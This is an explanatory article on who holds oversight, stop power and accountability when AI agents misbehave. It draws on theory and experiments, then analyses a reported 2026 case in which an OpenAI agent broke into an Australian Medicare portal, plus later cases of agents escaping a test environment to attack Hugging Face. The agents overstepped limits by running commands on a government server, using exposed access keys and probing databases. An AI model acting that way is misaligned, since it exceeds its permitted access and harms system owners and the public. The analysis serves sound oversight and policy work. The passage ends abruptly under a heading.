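# Representative oversight bodies for AI systems: who watches, who decides and who answers in an emergency

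## How responsibility goes unassigned, and what an oversight role consists of

A representative oversight body for AI is a group or office that watches an AI developer, or a particular AI system, on behalf of others, such as the general public, a regulator or a workforce. Some are boards and trusts that sit above AI companies. Others are government offices, or outside assessors who work inside the company. Most watch frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their work now extends to AI agents, AI systems that pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line.

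Oversight is mostly slow work, such as reading test results, asking questions and writing reports. An emergency is a situation in which serious harm may occur before ordinary decision procedures can finish. Somebody then has to notice the danger, decide what to do, do it, and afterwards answer for the decision. People tend to assume that somebody will take on these tasks if things get bad enough.

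Take an invented case. On a Friday evening an AI agent with a research task starts trying stolen passwords on the login page of a regional water company. Four organisations see traces of it. A cloud provider notices odd traffic leaving some rented machines. A security firm that monitors the water company's network sees the failed logins. At the developer, an automatic monitor flags the session and puts it in a queue for Monday. A university group that studies agents comes across the agent's working notes on a public web page. The university group assumes that the developer knows. The cloud provider assumes that the security firm has rung its client, the security firm takes the traffic for an authorised test, and the developer's night staff reckon that a real target would have complained by now. Nobody here is lazy or malicious, and the water company hears about it on Monday. (The late warning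 to Australia about an OpenAI agent, in 2026, is a real relative of this case.)

The name for this is unassigned responsibility: a task must be done, but no identified person has the duty to do it.

### The parts of an emergency role

Declaring that "the developer" or "the authorities" should handle emergencies helps less than one might think, because a working role has several parts, and any of them can be missing while the rest are in place.

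The most obvious part of an oversight role is the duty itself, a shared understanding among colleagues that a task belongs to a particular person. Without it, situations like the Friday evening described above arise. That person also needs information. The water company may have an engineer on call all weekend, but she won't hear about the problem if nobody at the university has her number. The role also requires authority, meaning the recognised power to make decisions that others must follow. An officer without it may see exactly what the agent is doing but can only warn people who are free to ignore the warnings. The authority that matters most in an AI emergency is stop power, the authority to halt a training run, a deployment or a piece of work before anyone has settled the dispute about it.

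An officer can also have the authority to halt an agent but lack the means to do it. The officer might order a halt, only to learn that the agent runs in dozens of copies, that no single command stops them all, and that the one engineer with the right credentials is asleep. The role therefore needs the resources to carry out a halt, and a deputy who can order one when the officer is unreachable, such as on a plane.

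When designing an oversight role, people most easily forget to give the officer someone to answer to. An officer who answers to nobody can neglect the job for years without anyone finding out. A less obvious problem arises when an officer halts expensive work over an alarm that proves false. If no outside body judges whether the halt was reasonable given what the officer knew, the only judges are the people whose work was interrupted, and the next officer will be more reluctant to order a halt.

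These failures look different from outside, which helps identify the fix. If nobody raised a warning, that suggests nobody had the duty to watch or the watchers lacked information. Repeated warnings that nobody acted on suggest that the watchers lacked authority, which a company can't fix by hiring more of them.

IAPP's *AI incident response plans*, an article for companies from an association of privacy professionals, lists questions that staff should be able to answer during an incident: who notifies whom and at what stage, whether anyone has practised the policy, and who can make the "no-go" decision to pause operations. It recommends that a specific individual or team own the plan, and suggests that this could be an ethics board or a governance committee. A board or committee seems fine for drafting a plan, but less suited to handling an emergency outside office hours. Fire services prefer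 incident command, which puts one commander in charge of an emergency.

### Many hands, and machines that learn

One reason capable organisations leave such a role empty is that large organisations spread every decision over many people. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He argued that so many officials contribute to a decision in so many ways that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. The usual responses are to hold either the person at the top or everyone together responsible. Thompson thought that both distort the idea of responsibility, and he proposed to keep asking which individuals are responsible.

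Thompson (2017) argues in *Designing Responsibility* that a person is responsible for an outcome insofar as their acts or omissions helped cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance is no excuse if the person was negligent in not knowing. Thompson also rejects the common excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." This is often true in an organisation, because people are replaceable. But if it excuses one person, it also excuses each of their replacements, and then no one is responsible.

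In the water company's case, any one of the four organisations could have prevented the delay with a phone call, so the silence of each is a cause of it. But Thompson observed that when people pick out one cause among many as the important one, they rely on what they had a right to expect of the person concerned. An oil executive's dereliction of duty, for example, may count for more than the mistakes of the crew on the rig, even if it contributed less to the spill. Where nobody has the duty, nobody has failed to meet an expectation, so there is no one in particular to blame.

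Thompson accepted that individual blame has limits, since an organisation can do more damage than the sum of everyone's faults. He therefore focused on the organisation's design rather than on outcomes. He proposed that an organisation name particular people as overseers, who watch its structure, make or recommend changes, and take the blame if they neglect to. They should be knowledgeable and independent, meaning free of undue pressure. He recognised that these requirements conflict, because the best knowledge of an organisation comes from working there for years and having friends who share information. He also noticed that the people who knew about a defect may not have been the ones with the power to fix it. This failure belongs with the missing parts described above. However, his overseers are meant to fix bad structures, which is slow work, and his proposal does not give them stop power.

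Machines that learn make responsibility harder to assign. Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, meaning that they know the relevant facts and can choose among real alternatives. The principle is easy to apply to an ordinary machine, because its manual sets out what it will do. An operator who runs the machine by the manual takes on the responsibility, but if the machine doesn't behave as the manual describes, the manufacturer is responsible.

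A learning machine changes its own rules while it runs. Matthias imagined an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting and somebody loses a lot of money. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had adjusted its parameters to the traffic in the building, and that nobody could have predicted what it would do that morning. The error was also not a defect in the usual sense, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for cases like this, in which nobody has enough control over the machine's actions to take responsibility for them.

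Matthias narrowed the gap in a footnote, conceding that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. Thompson's treatment of ignorance narrows it further, because an executive need not have foreseen the particular mistake to be responsible, only that mistakes of that kind were likely. By the same reasoning, a developer that could not have predicted which login page its agent would attack may still be responsible if it had every reason to expect that the agent would eventually attack one. Later philosophers have also questioned whether the gap is a single problem, and Santoni de Sio and a co-author (2021) treated it as several.

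The gap concerns blame, which is separate from responsibility for acting now. A firefighter has a duty to put out a fire that she neither caused nor foresaw, because her employer gave her that duty. No theory of control prevents us from giving someone the same kind of duty towards a misbehaving agent. Public argument has mostly focused on blame instead. McCabe's *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?* describes an unlikely coalition that formed in 2026 around the idea that AI companies should be legally responsible when their systems go rogue. Liability of that kind may well push companies to fill the empty roles in advance, but it doesn't settle who must respond in an emergency.

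Assigning blame after a failure can improve the response to the next one if the blame is specific. Thompson criticised the 9/11 Commission for deliberately declining to judge individuals. He argued that when an inquiry does not identify who erred, it is harder to separate personal mistakes from structural defects, so the findings give weaker guidance on what to change.

### What bystanders do

Many hands and learning machines can leave a duty belonging to no one. Experiments have tested whether people act anyway, though with individuals rather than organisations. *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) begins with the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York, which 38 neighbours had reportedly watched without calling the police. Commentators blamed apathy, but Darley and Latané suspected that the number of onlookers was the cause. Several onlookers share the duty to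 help and the blame for not helping, and if they cannot see one another, each can suppose that help is already on its way.

They tested this on 72 students at New York University. Each student sat alone in a room and joined a discussion about college life over an intercom. The other voices were recordings. One of them mentioned early on that he was prone to seizures, and on his next turn he began to stammer, asked for help, choked and went quiet. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could not consult the others or find out what they were doing. Some students believed that they alone could hear the victim, some that one other person could, and some that four others could. The researchers timed how long each student took to leave the room and enter the corridor, where an assistant sat at the far end.

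Eighty-five percent of the students who thought they were alone with the victim reported the seizure before the recording ended, about two minutes in. The figure was 62% for those who believed one other person was listening and 31% for those who believed four others were. Average times to report were 52, 93 and 166 seconds, respectively. Everyone in the "alone" group eventually reported the seizure, compared with 62% of those who believed four others were listening. The groups were small (13, 26 and 13 students), but the differences are large. The students who stayed put were still concerned about the victim. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, and Darley and Latané's impression was that they were still undecided and had never chosen not to help.

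The victim needs only one person to help. By Darley and Latané's formula, if each of n onlookers helps with probability P, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − P)^n. With five onlookers and the 31% figure, the victim's chance of help by the end of the fit is 84%, practically the same as with a single onlooker. But after 45 seconds, about half of the lone listeners had acted, while nobody in the largest group had. In this experiment, then, the larger group delayed help more than it reduced the chance of getting it, and in an emergency delay alone can do serious harm.

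Later research supports the effect on individuals but limits what one can conclude from it. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011) pooled 105 effects from studies with over 7,700 participants in *The Bystander-Effect* and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation. The reduction was smaller when people perceived the situation as dangerous, when a perpetrator was present, and when the bystanders knew one another.

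For *Would I be Helped?* (2020), Philpot, Liebst and colleagues watched 219 street-camera recordings of public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, with about 16 bystanders in the average clip. At least one bystander stepped in to calm things or help in 90.9% of the conflicts, and the odds that somebody would were 1.1 times as high for each additional bystander. These results contradict the idea that a crowd will usually stand by and do nothing. They also pointed out that later work questions the story of the 38 witnesses. Their study did not test whether any given person becomes less willing to help in a crowd, and it could not establish causes because nobody assigned the crowds at random.

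The Friday evening arguably resembles the intercom setting most closely. A street fight is visibly dangerous and the bystanders can watch each other react, whereas the four organisations saw log entries and could not see one another. This comparison should not carry too much weight, because Stalder's 2008 reanalysis of older experiments, cited by Philpot and colleagues, found that larger groups gave more help even when the bystanders were separated. More watchers probably make it more likely that somebody eventually acts, but it is unclear how soon that would happen or whether anyone can count on it.

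### The volunteer's dilemma, and what naming someone changes

In *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985), the sociologist Andreas Diekmann modeled the bystanders' situation as a game in which one volunteer is enough to secure a benefit for everybody. The volunteer ends up worse off than the others, so each player would rather someone else did it. If they all wait, nobody gets the benefit.

Let c be the cost of acting and b the larger loss that each person suffers if nobody acts. There are N people, all in the same position, and they cannot talk. Suppose that each of them waits with probability q. A person who acts pays c for certain. A person who waits loses b only if the other N − 1 people also wait, which happens with probability q^(N−1), so waiting costs b × q^(N−1) on average. If one option were cheaper, everyone would choose it, and then it would no longer be the cheaper one. The symmetric equilibrium,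 in which everybody follows the same rule and nobody gains by departing from it, is therefore the point where the two costs are equal:

q^(N−1) = c/b, so that q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)).

The chance that all N people wait is q^N, or (c/b)^(N/(N−1)). If the burden of acting is a fifth of the loss from the disaster, so c/b = 0.2, the numbers are as follows.

| People who could act | Chance that a given person acts | Chance that nobody acts |
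|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 20 | 8% | 18% |
| Very many | near 0% | near 20% |

Adding players to this game makes it less likely that anyone volunteers, because each player's chance of volunteering falls by slightly more than enough to offset the extra person. The players do not benefit from volunteering less often, since on average each is exactly as badly off as if she had volunteered.

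In experiments, people volunteer more often than the equilibrium predicts. Diekmann (1993), in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, had students in Mannheim play versions of the game for money. When volunteering cost half the benefit, the equilibrium predicted that 50% of players in pairs would leave the job to the other, and 39% did. In groups of five, it predicted that 84% would leave it to others, and 72% did. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but that outcomes with no volunteer at all became rarer as groups grew, the opposite of what it predicts. The right-hand column of the table is therefore a poor forecast of behaviour, though still a fair account of the incentive to wait.

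The game also has N other equilibria, in each of which one particular person acts and the rest leave it to her. These are far better, but without coordination nobody knows which one they are in. Naming a person solves this problem. Once everyone expects her to act, nobody else has a reason to, and since nobody else will, she would rather give up c by acting than lose b.

A group seems to need an explicit assignment of responsibility even when one member is slightly better placed to act than the rest. In Diekmann's experiment in Mannheim, some players had lower costs of acting than others. In pairs where one player's cost was 10 and the other's was 50, only 5% of the lower-cost players held back, compared with 81% of the higher-cost players. With costs of 40 and 50, the figures were closer, at 33% and 55%. In groups of five with one player at 40 and four at 50, the pattern reversed, and 70%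 of the lower-cost players held back, compared with 44% of the others.

Naming one person to act gives everyone else a reason to stand back. If the named person acts with probability r and the others do nothing, the chance that nobody acts is 1 − r. With the numbers in the table, naming one person out of five improves on the equilibrium only if she is more than about 87% reliable, and naming one out of two only if she is more than 96% reliable. An officer whose phone is off for half of every weekend is reachable only about 86% of the time, which is worse than having no officer in either case. Adding a deputy can reduce the risk considerably. If officer and deputy each respond nine times in ten, and independently, both fail one time in a hundred. The deputy helps much less if they sit in the same meetings and depend on the same network.

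Assigning the task to a named person works by itself only if that person shares in the loss. An officer at an AI company who acts may bear all the consequences of acting, such as a delayed launch and furious colleagues, while the loss from not acting falls on the customers of a water company she has never heard of. She may well be better off waiting. Her motivation to act then has to come from outside the game, from her conscience or from somebody who will ask what she did.

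### Acting for others, and answering for it

Such an officer acts on behalf of people who are not present, so she is in some sense their representative. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin, in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), distinguished several meanings of the word. A representative may be someone whom others have authorised to act for them, someone who must answer to them afterwards, someone who resembles them as a sample resembles a population, or someone who pursues their interests while remaining responsive to what they want. One person can be a representative in some of these senses but not others. An engineer whom a developer appoints to look after the interests of outsiders may do so conscientiously, although they did not choose her, cannot remove her and have little in common with her. When a company or a government calls a body representative, it helps to ask which of these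 senses applies.

The standard definition of accountability comes from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, who described it in 2007 as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify her conduct, the forum can question her and pass judgement, and she may face consequences. By this definition, a company that publishes a safety report but takes no questions is not yet accountable, because there is no forum that can question it.

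The forum need not be made up of the people the actor represents. The officer in the invented case might act for the water company's customers but answer to a regulator or to her own board. The customers then depend on what that forum chooses to ask, and on whether it ever learns that something happened on the Friday evening.

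## The OpenAI agent in Australian government systems: a warning with no clear recipient

In June 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI noticed in August and reported the break-in by email to a public inbox in September. The news took nine more days to reach the prime minister's office. Prime minister Anthony Albanese has called the direct consequences minor, but the delay deserves attention because the warning moved slowly even though most of the people who handled it acted defensibly.

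### What the agent did

The agent was researching how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, TechRadar reported in *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government*. OpenAI was running it internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public portal with figures on the national health insurance scheme.

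There it found a way to make the server run commands sent through the public interface, without an account or password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, listed the files on the server, then created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or anyone's credentials.

OpenAI later disclosed similar cases. Agents had found an exposed access key for a Victorian health reporting system and used it to retrieve configuration details and survey statistics. Another model, researching wildfires, had sent crafted queries to a fire-history service in New South Wales to work out details of a database that the service was not meant to expose. By October, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, the company had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of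 it non-public, on at least five federal and state government websites.

### Who knew, and who could act

Much of what outsiders know about the warning comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Senator Fatima Payman requested them, and Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled them in parliament on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets them out hour by hour. The table adds dates from Albanese's account, which Asianet Newsable reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*, and from the Guardian's reporting, which Bot Mutiny relayed in *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

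| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew by then | Who could act, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gets into the portal | Nobody, as far as anyone has shown | OpenAI could have stopped the agent; Services Australia, which runs the portal, could have closed the hole |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | OpenAI | OpenAI could warn Australia |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia | Still only OpenAI | Services Australia could repair the portal once somebody read the email |
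| 11 September | Staff open the email | The agency's cybersecurity team | The team could investigate and repair |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and tells the Australian Signals Directorate | The national cyber security agency | The Directorate could help with the investigation |
| About 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute | The centre of government | They could coordinate agencies and press OpenAI for answers |
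| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details | No one new | OpenAI could supply evidence |
| 24 September | News of the breach is public in Australia | The public | Parliament and the press could ask questions |
| 6 October | OpenAI appears before a parliamentary inquiry | The inquiry, with OpenAI's explanation | Members could question the company |

The break-in took place between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. Most accounts use the American date, and Albanese counted 84 days from then to the email (83 if both dates are Australian). OpenAI's security team recorded the incident about eight weeks after the break-in, and the email followed about four weeks later.

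The three delays had different causes. For eight weeks nobody knew. For four weeks OpenAI knew and had no legal duty to tell anyone. For nine days the Australian government had the warning, but it had not reached the people who could coordinate a response.

### Four weeks at OpenAI

OpenAI found the break-in while reviewing what it described as billions of agent evaluation and training runs. It began the review after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the inquiry in Sydney that the company had waited because it "wanted to understand more of the facts before we spoke to the impacted parties".

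This reason is reasonable, since a company that reports too early may get the facts wrong, and officials may waste days on a false alarm. But Services Australia could have started work with just the name of the affected page and a sentence about the flaw. While OpenAI gathered the remaining facts, anyone else who found the flaw could have exploited it. Kwon conceded the point at the hearing, saying the company had learned that it is better to inform people even with partial information. He promised immediate notice and regular updates in future.

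OpenAI also had a written policy that allowed for delay. On 16 September, six days after the email, it published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six reports, none of which covered the Australian case. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* suggests the case was left out because OpenAI puts cases affecting a third party on a "Slow Track". The company intends to publish an initial notice in such cases "as soon as possible". There are good security reasons not to disclose a security hole to the public before its owner has closed it, but they don't justify a delay in telling the owner.

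At least one conversation could have shortened the delay. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in California in early September, roughly a week before the email. By Marles's account, Altman did not mention the breach. Altman may not have known about it by then. A large company's security team can easily know about an incident while no one is responsible for telling the chief executive before a meeting with the affected country's deputy leader.

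No Australian law required anyone to report the breach. According to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that the decision to notify was at their own discretion. OpenAI therefore faced all the consequences of reporting, while others would face the consequences of its silence. It did report the breach, though late, and Kwon agreed at the hearing that without the email, the breach "might not have been discovered". Anyone designing a reporting rule should worry that the only witness was also the company with the most to lose.

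### An inbox that staff checked once a day

At 2.42 on a Thursday morning, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for members of the public to report security problems. The company reported "a security vulnerability identified during our review of OpenAI model activity" and offered to brief the agency's security team.

The address would have been correct for an independent researcher reporting a bug, and the tone roughly right. Gallagher later said that staff checked the inbox once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. Staff reached OpenAI's message at 2.12 on Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived. On Monday they began checking whether the vulnerability was real, and the agency's head of information security gave other executives "an initial heads-up". On Tuesday they confirmed it with help from penetration testers (specialists who attack a system to find its weaknesses).

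The wording of the message probably mattered as much as the address it was sent to. Staff who receive a vulnerability report sensibly check first whether the vulnerability exists, and they spent two working days doing so. If the message had opened by saying that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government server in June, they would have asked other questions, such as what the agent took and where else it had been. OpenAI could have answered these far better than the agency's own analysts, yet Services Australia first contacted the company for details on 22 September, twelve days after the offer of a briefing.

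The agency's Cyber Security Operation Centre runs around the clock, and its analysts worked on the case on the Monday night. A warning emailed at 2.42 am on a Thursday could have reached them within minutes if messages to the public inbox had gone to the centre, or if OpenAI had known whom to ring.

The ANAO, Australia's national audit office, had already found weaknesses in this area in a 2024 performance audit of how two agencies managed cyber incidents. According to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024), the ANAO rated the arrangements at Services Australia "partly effective" and found the agency poorly placed to keep operating or recover after a major breach. Services Australia agreed to ten recommendations. The audit covered ordinary cyber incidents and can't prove that those weaknesses slowed this response, but it makes it harder to attribute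 the inbox delay to bad luck alone.

Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate on 15 September, the day of the confirmation, and told Gallagher that week. The prime minister's office, the cyber coordinator and the AI Safety Institute were not told until about the 19th, and it is unclear whose job it was to tell them. The technical staff clearly had to tell their own executives and, presumably, the Directorate, and they did both once they were sure. But the incident was a diplomatic problem and a question about AI as well as a flaw in a portal, and a cybersecurity team at a benefits agency is not obviously the right group to judge those wider issues.

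### A crisis plan that nobody had reason to open

Australia already had arrangements for such incidents on paper. The *Keep Australians safe* part of the National AI Plan, from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, puts AI-related incidents under the Australian Government Crisis Management Framework, the government's general plan for handling crises. Agencies remain responsible for what happens within their own domains.

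A plan of that kind assigns roles once officials recognise a crisis. In the second week of September, the only officials who knew about the problem had a bug report to check. They had little reason to use the national crisis plan, because a flaw in a statistics website isn't a national crisis by any ordinary standard.

Leaving responsibility with each agency makes sense when the agency knows its own servers best, but it also leaves each AI incident with whichever agency was affected. Services Australia could see activity on its Medicare portal but not that agents from the same company had also been in health and wildfire systems run by two states, and the states could not see the Medicare portal. Only OpenAI could see all of this activity, and a crisis plan for Australian officials does not bind an American company or specify whom it should contact.

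Australia also had two new AI bodies, but neither regulated AI companies. The AI Safety Institute monitors and tests new models, and the government created the Office of AI in July 2026 to oversee the design of national standards. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, said in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (2026) that "we have no federal oversight of AI models". The institute was among the last to hear about the agent, although it was probably the part of government best able to understand what such an agent might do next.

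In a written answer to the parliamentary inquiry, the Australian Federal Police confirmed that they had not begun an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, published by HeadTopics, includes that answer and also states that the agent broke no current law. The Associated Press was more cautious in *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, carried by Boston 25 News, and called the legal position unclear. The government had asked for urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence. But no official had made the report that would have started a police inquiry, even though an intruder had been inside a government server and the prime minister had called this unacceptable in front of the world's press. Perhaps the lawyers advised against it, or each agency may have thought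 it was another agency's job.

### The eighteen recommendations

Albanese ordered a rapid review in September, and on 10 November his government accepted all 18 of its recommendations. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led the review, with help from the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the Office of AI, the Australian Signals Directorate, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. The agency that had left the email unread for a day and a half therefore helped to assess how the government had handled it.

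The government published the recommendations but withheld the report itself, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Marles said that the report "makes clear that we have really good cybersecurity protections in place right now", but outsiders cannot check this. In Mark Bovens's terms, OpenAI had a forum, because a parliamentary committee questioned it in public. Altman declined to attend and sent Kwon instead. The officials largely answered to one another until Payman's request led to the release of the emails.

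The recommendations are worded more softly than the headlines about them. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes both the department's text and the prime minister's release, so readers can distinguish a duty from a request to consider one.

| Measure | What the government has committed to | Who would hold the role or duty |
|---|---|---|
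| Mandatory reporting with a deadline (recommendation 3) | To "consider" it; the prime minister's release goes further and promises a law | AI companies |
| Protection for those who report incidents and near misses (recommendation 4) | To explore options | Not settled |
| Criminal penalties, including a "failure to prevent" offence (recommendation 8) | To consider options | The Attorney-General's Department studies it; companies would carry the duty |
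| An AI safety regulator with power to impose penalties | To propose it in legislation | A new regulator |
| Independent evaluation of models | To require it in the same legislation | Companies must allow it; the AI Safety Institute would carry it out |

Albanese told reporters that the recommendations "include mandatory AI company reporting", but recommendation 3 says only to "consider" this. He was describing what his government intends to do, and there is no particular reason to doubt that intention. Still, in November 2026 an AI company that found another break-in was as free to keep quiet about it as OpenAI had been in August. Recommendation 8 currently contains the clearest assignment of these three recommendations, giving a named department the job of studying the criminal law.

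The firmer promises are in the prime minister's release. The law firm Piper Alderman, in *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), lists six proposed duties for frontier developers. They would have to keep security controls at every stage of development and deployment, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, notify the government of incidents rapidly, publish their safety frameworks, and respond as standards change. The firm notes that there is no draft law, no start date and no threshold for deciding which companies the duties would cover. The legislation had not been introduced by early December, and Albanese plans to introduce it in 2027. The national AI standards should come sooner, by the end of 2026, and he said they would set out a proper way to notify the government.

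This list does not include a stop power in the sense used in the first section. The regulator could fine a company after a breach, but the government has not yet said whether the regulator could order a developer to halt an agent while the agent is inside a government server.

The proposed "failure to prevent" offence addresses what Matthias called the responsibility gap. Ordinary hacking offences usually depend on what a person knew or intended, and nobody at OpenAI intended the agent to enter the portal. Under the new offence, prosecutors would ask whether the company had taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether the June incident would have broken the proposed laws.

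Recommendation 4, by contrast, mentions protections "analogous to existing Limited Use protections", which restrict what Australian officials may do with information that a company gives them about a cyber incident. Piper Alderman notes that the announcement of the new duties leaves these protections out. If only OpenAI could have discovered the break-in, a law that punishes the break-in and offers no protection for reporting it early gives the next company a reason not to look very hard. But generous protection could let a careless company escape the consequences by reporting promptly. A sensible compromise would protect the act of reporting and leave the company liable for its carelessness, though this would be difficult to draft because the report is often the best evidence of the carelessness.

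### What a deadline would have changed

The European Union and California already set deadlines for reporting some AI incidents. If Australia had required companies to report within 72 hours of discovering an incident, and the clock had started on 12 August, the warning would have come by 15 August, almost four weeks earlier than it did. The deadline would not have affected the eight weeks before 12 August, when nobody knew about the incident, or the nine days after the warning.

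The Digital Cooperation Organisation, an intergovernmental body, made a similar point in a September 2026 report on national cyber defence, summarised in Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus urged to strengthen cyber defences as AI threats accelerate* (2026). Cyprus requires an early warning of a cyber incident within six hours and a fuller notice within 72, which is strict by European standards. The organisation warned that such a duty is worth little if the team that receives the notice can't act on it. It gave the example of Costa Rica, where a ransomware campaign hit the government in 2022. The country had a strategy, a responsible ministry and a response team, and an audit had already identified the ministry that later failed. But it lacked money, an operational plan and an enforceable duty to report. The response cost about 14 times what the ten affected institutions had together spent on cybersecurity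 the year before.

The Australian Computer Society raised the same worry about the planned regulator. Its chief executive asked of the staff who would test models and investigate incidents, "Where are those people in the plan?" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

The nine-day delay probably did no damage in this case, because the agent had finished its work in June. But future delays could matter more. Burke said that the time between the detection of a vulnerability and its exploitation has fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. At that speed, an email that goes unread for 36 hours may be read only after the attack. The number of warnings will probably grow too. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it had informed more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents. If each organisation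 has its own public inbox and its own practice for checking it at weekends, some warnings will be missed even when the sender is prompt and honest.

### The nuclear precedent

Governments have dealt with a similar warning problem before. Reactor number four at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded in the early hours of 26 April 1986. On the morning of 28 April, workers at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant set off radiation alarms, and Sweden began looking for the source. Moscow acknowledged the accident that evening. Five months later, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident under the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body. The convention came into force that October.

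The convention defines in advance what triggers the duty. The trigger is an accident that releases radioactive material, or is likely to, where the material has crossed or may cross a border and could affect safety in another state. The duty covers the government's own facilities and activities and those of companies and people under the state's jurisdiction or control.

Once the trigger is met, the state must notify the countries that may be affected "forthwith", either directly or through the IAEA. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, along with any other information it has, such as the likely cause and the weather conditions that would carry the release. The simple answer to Kwon's dilemma about partial information here is that the state passes on what it knows at the time and adds to it at suitable intervals. It must also respond promptly when an affected state asks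 for more.

Article 7 requires every state to tell the IAEA and the other states which authority is responsible and which point of contact issues and receives notifications. Those contacts must be available at all times. States must report any changes, and the IAEA keeps the list up to date. It also holds exercises, some of which simply test whether the contact points respond. If Australia and the United States had had an equivalent list for AI incidents, someone at OpenAI or in Washington could have looked up an office in Canberra with a person on duty at 2.42 in the morning.

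The convention has weak points. It requires notice "forthwith" but sets no deadline in hours. The state where the accident happened judges whether the release could matter to its neighbours, so a government that wants to hide an accident can persuade itself that it couldn't. There is no penalty for late notice.

Two differences also make the AI version harder. Radiation can reveal an accident that a government is reluctant to report, as it did at Forsmark, whereas Services Australia noticed nothing in its own server for twelve weeks. A government also normally knows its nuclear plants well because it licenses and inspects them, but it may learn of an AI agent's break-in only if the company chooses to mention it. A treaty between governments would therefore need domestic laws that require companies to report, because otherwise the official on duty in Washington would have nothing to pass on.

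### A channel between Washington and Beijing

The nearest thing to such an arrangement between the two leading AI powers was announced on 25 September 2026. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States said the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The next exchange was due by November. In its own statement a day later, China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

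The difference over the name may be harmless. It matters more who would answer a message and what would oblige either side to send one, and the announcement does not appear to have settled either point. An agent that escapes from an American company and enters a Chinese hospital network would seem an obvious case for the channel. A Chinese model that behaves strangely inside a laboratory but never gets out is a much less obvious one. Each government would especially want to hear about a malfunction in the other's military systems, but would be most reluctant to report one in its own. Without an agreed trigger, each side has to decide during the incident whether to send a message, and its intelligence services would presumably advise against it.

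A line also helps only if someone answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers. China declined, although the two militaries had had ways to reach each other for years.

Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, has argued for drafting agreements on AI emergencies before a crisis comes. The nuclear convention is decent evidence for this. Its drafters could finish within five months of Chernobyl partly because they could draw on guidelines the IAEA had published in 1985 on reporting accidents across borders. But those guidelines were voluntary, and Moscow did not give a prompt warning in April 1986. Having a text ready seems to have saved months once the accident had made governments want a treaty.

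## The Hugging Face breach: who could stop the agents inside the company

A duty to report is useful only once the developer knows what its agents have done. Agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and, from 11 to 13 July 2026, attacked Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an unidentified AI system had broken in. OpenAI worked out that the system was its own on 20 July, about a week after the attack.

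OpenAI had people on call, a security tool that raised alarms and staff who knew how to shut things down, whereas in Australia the warning had no clear recipient. Several warnings reached people inside OpenAI, the first about six weeks before the attack, but the tests continued.

### The warnings

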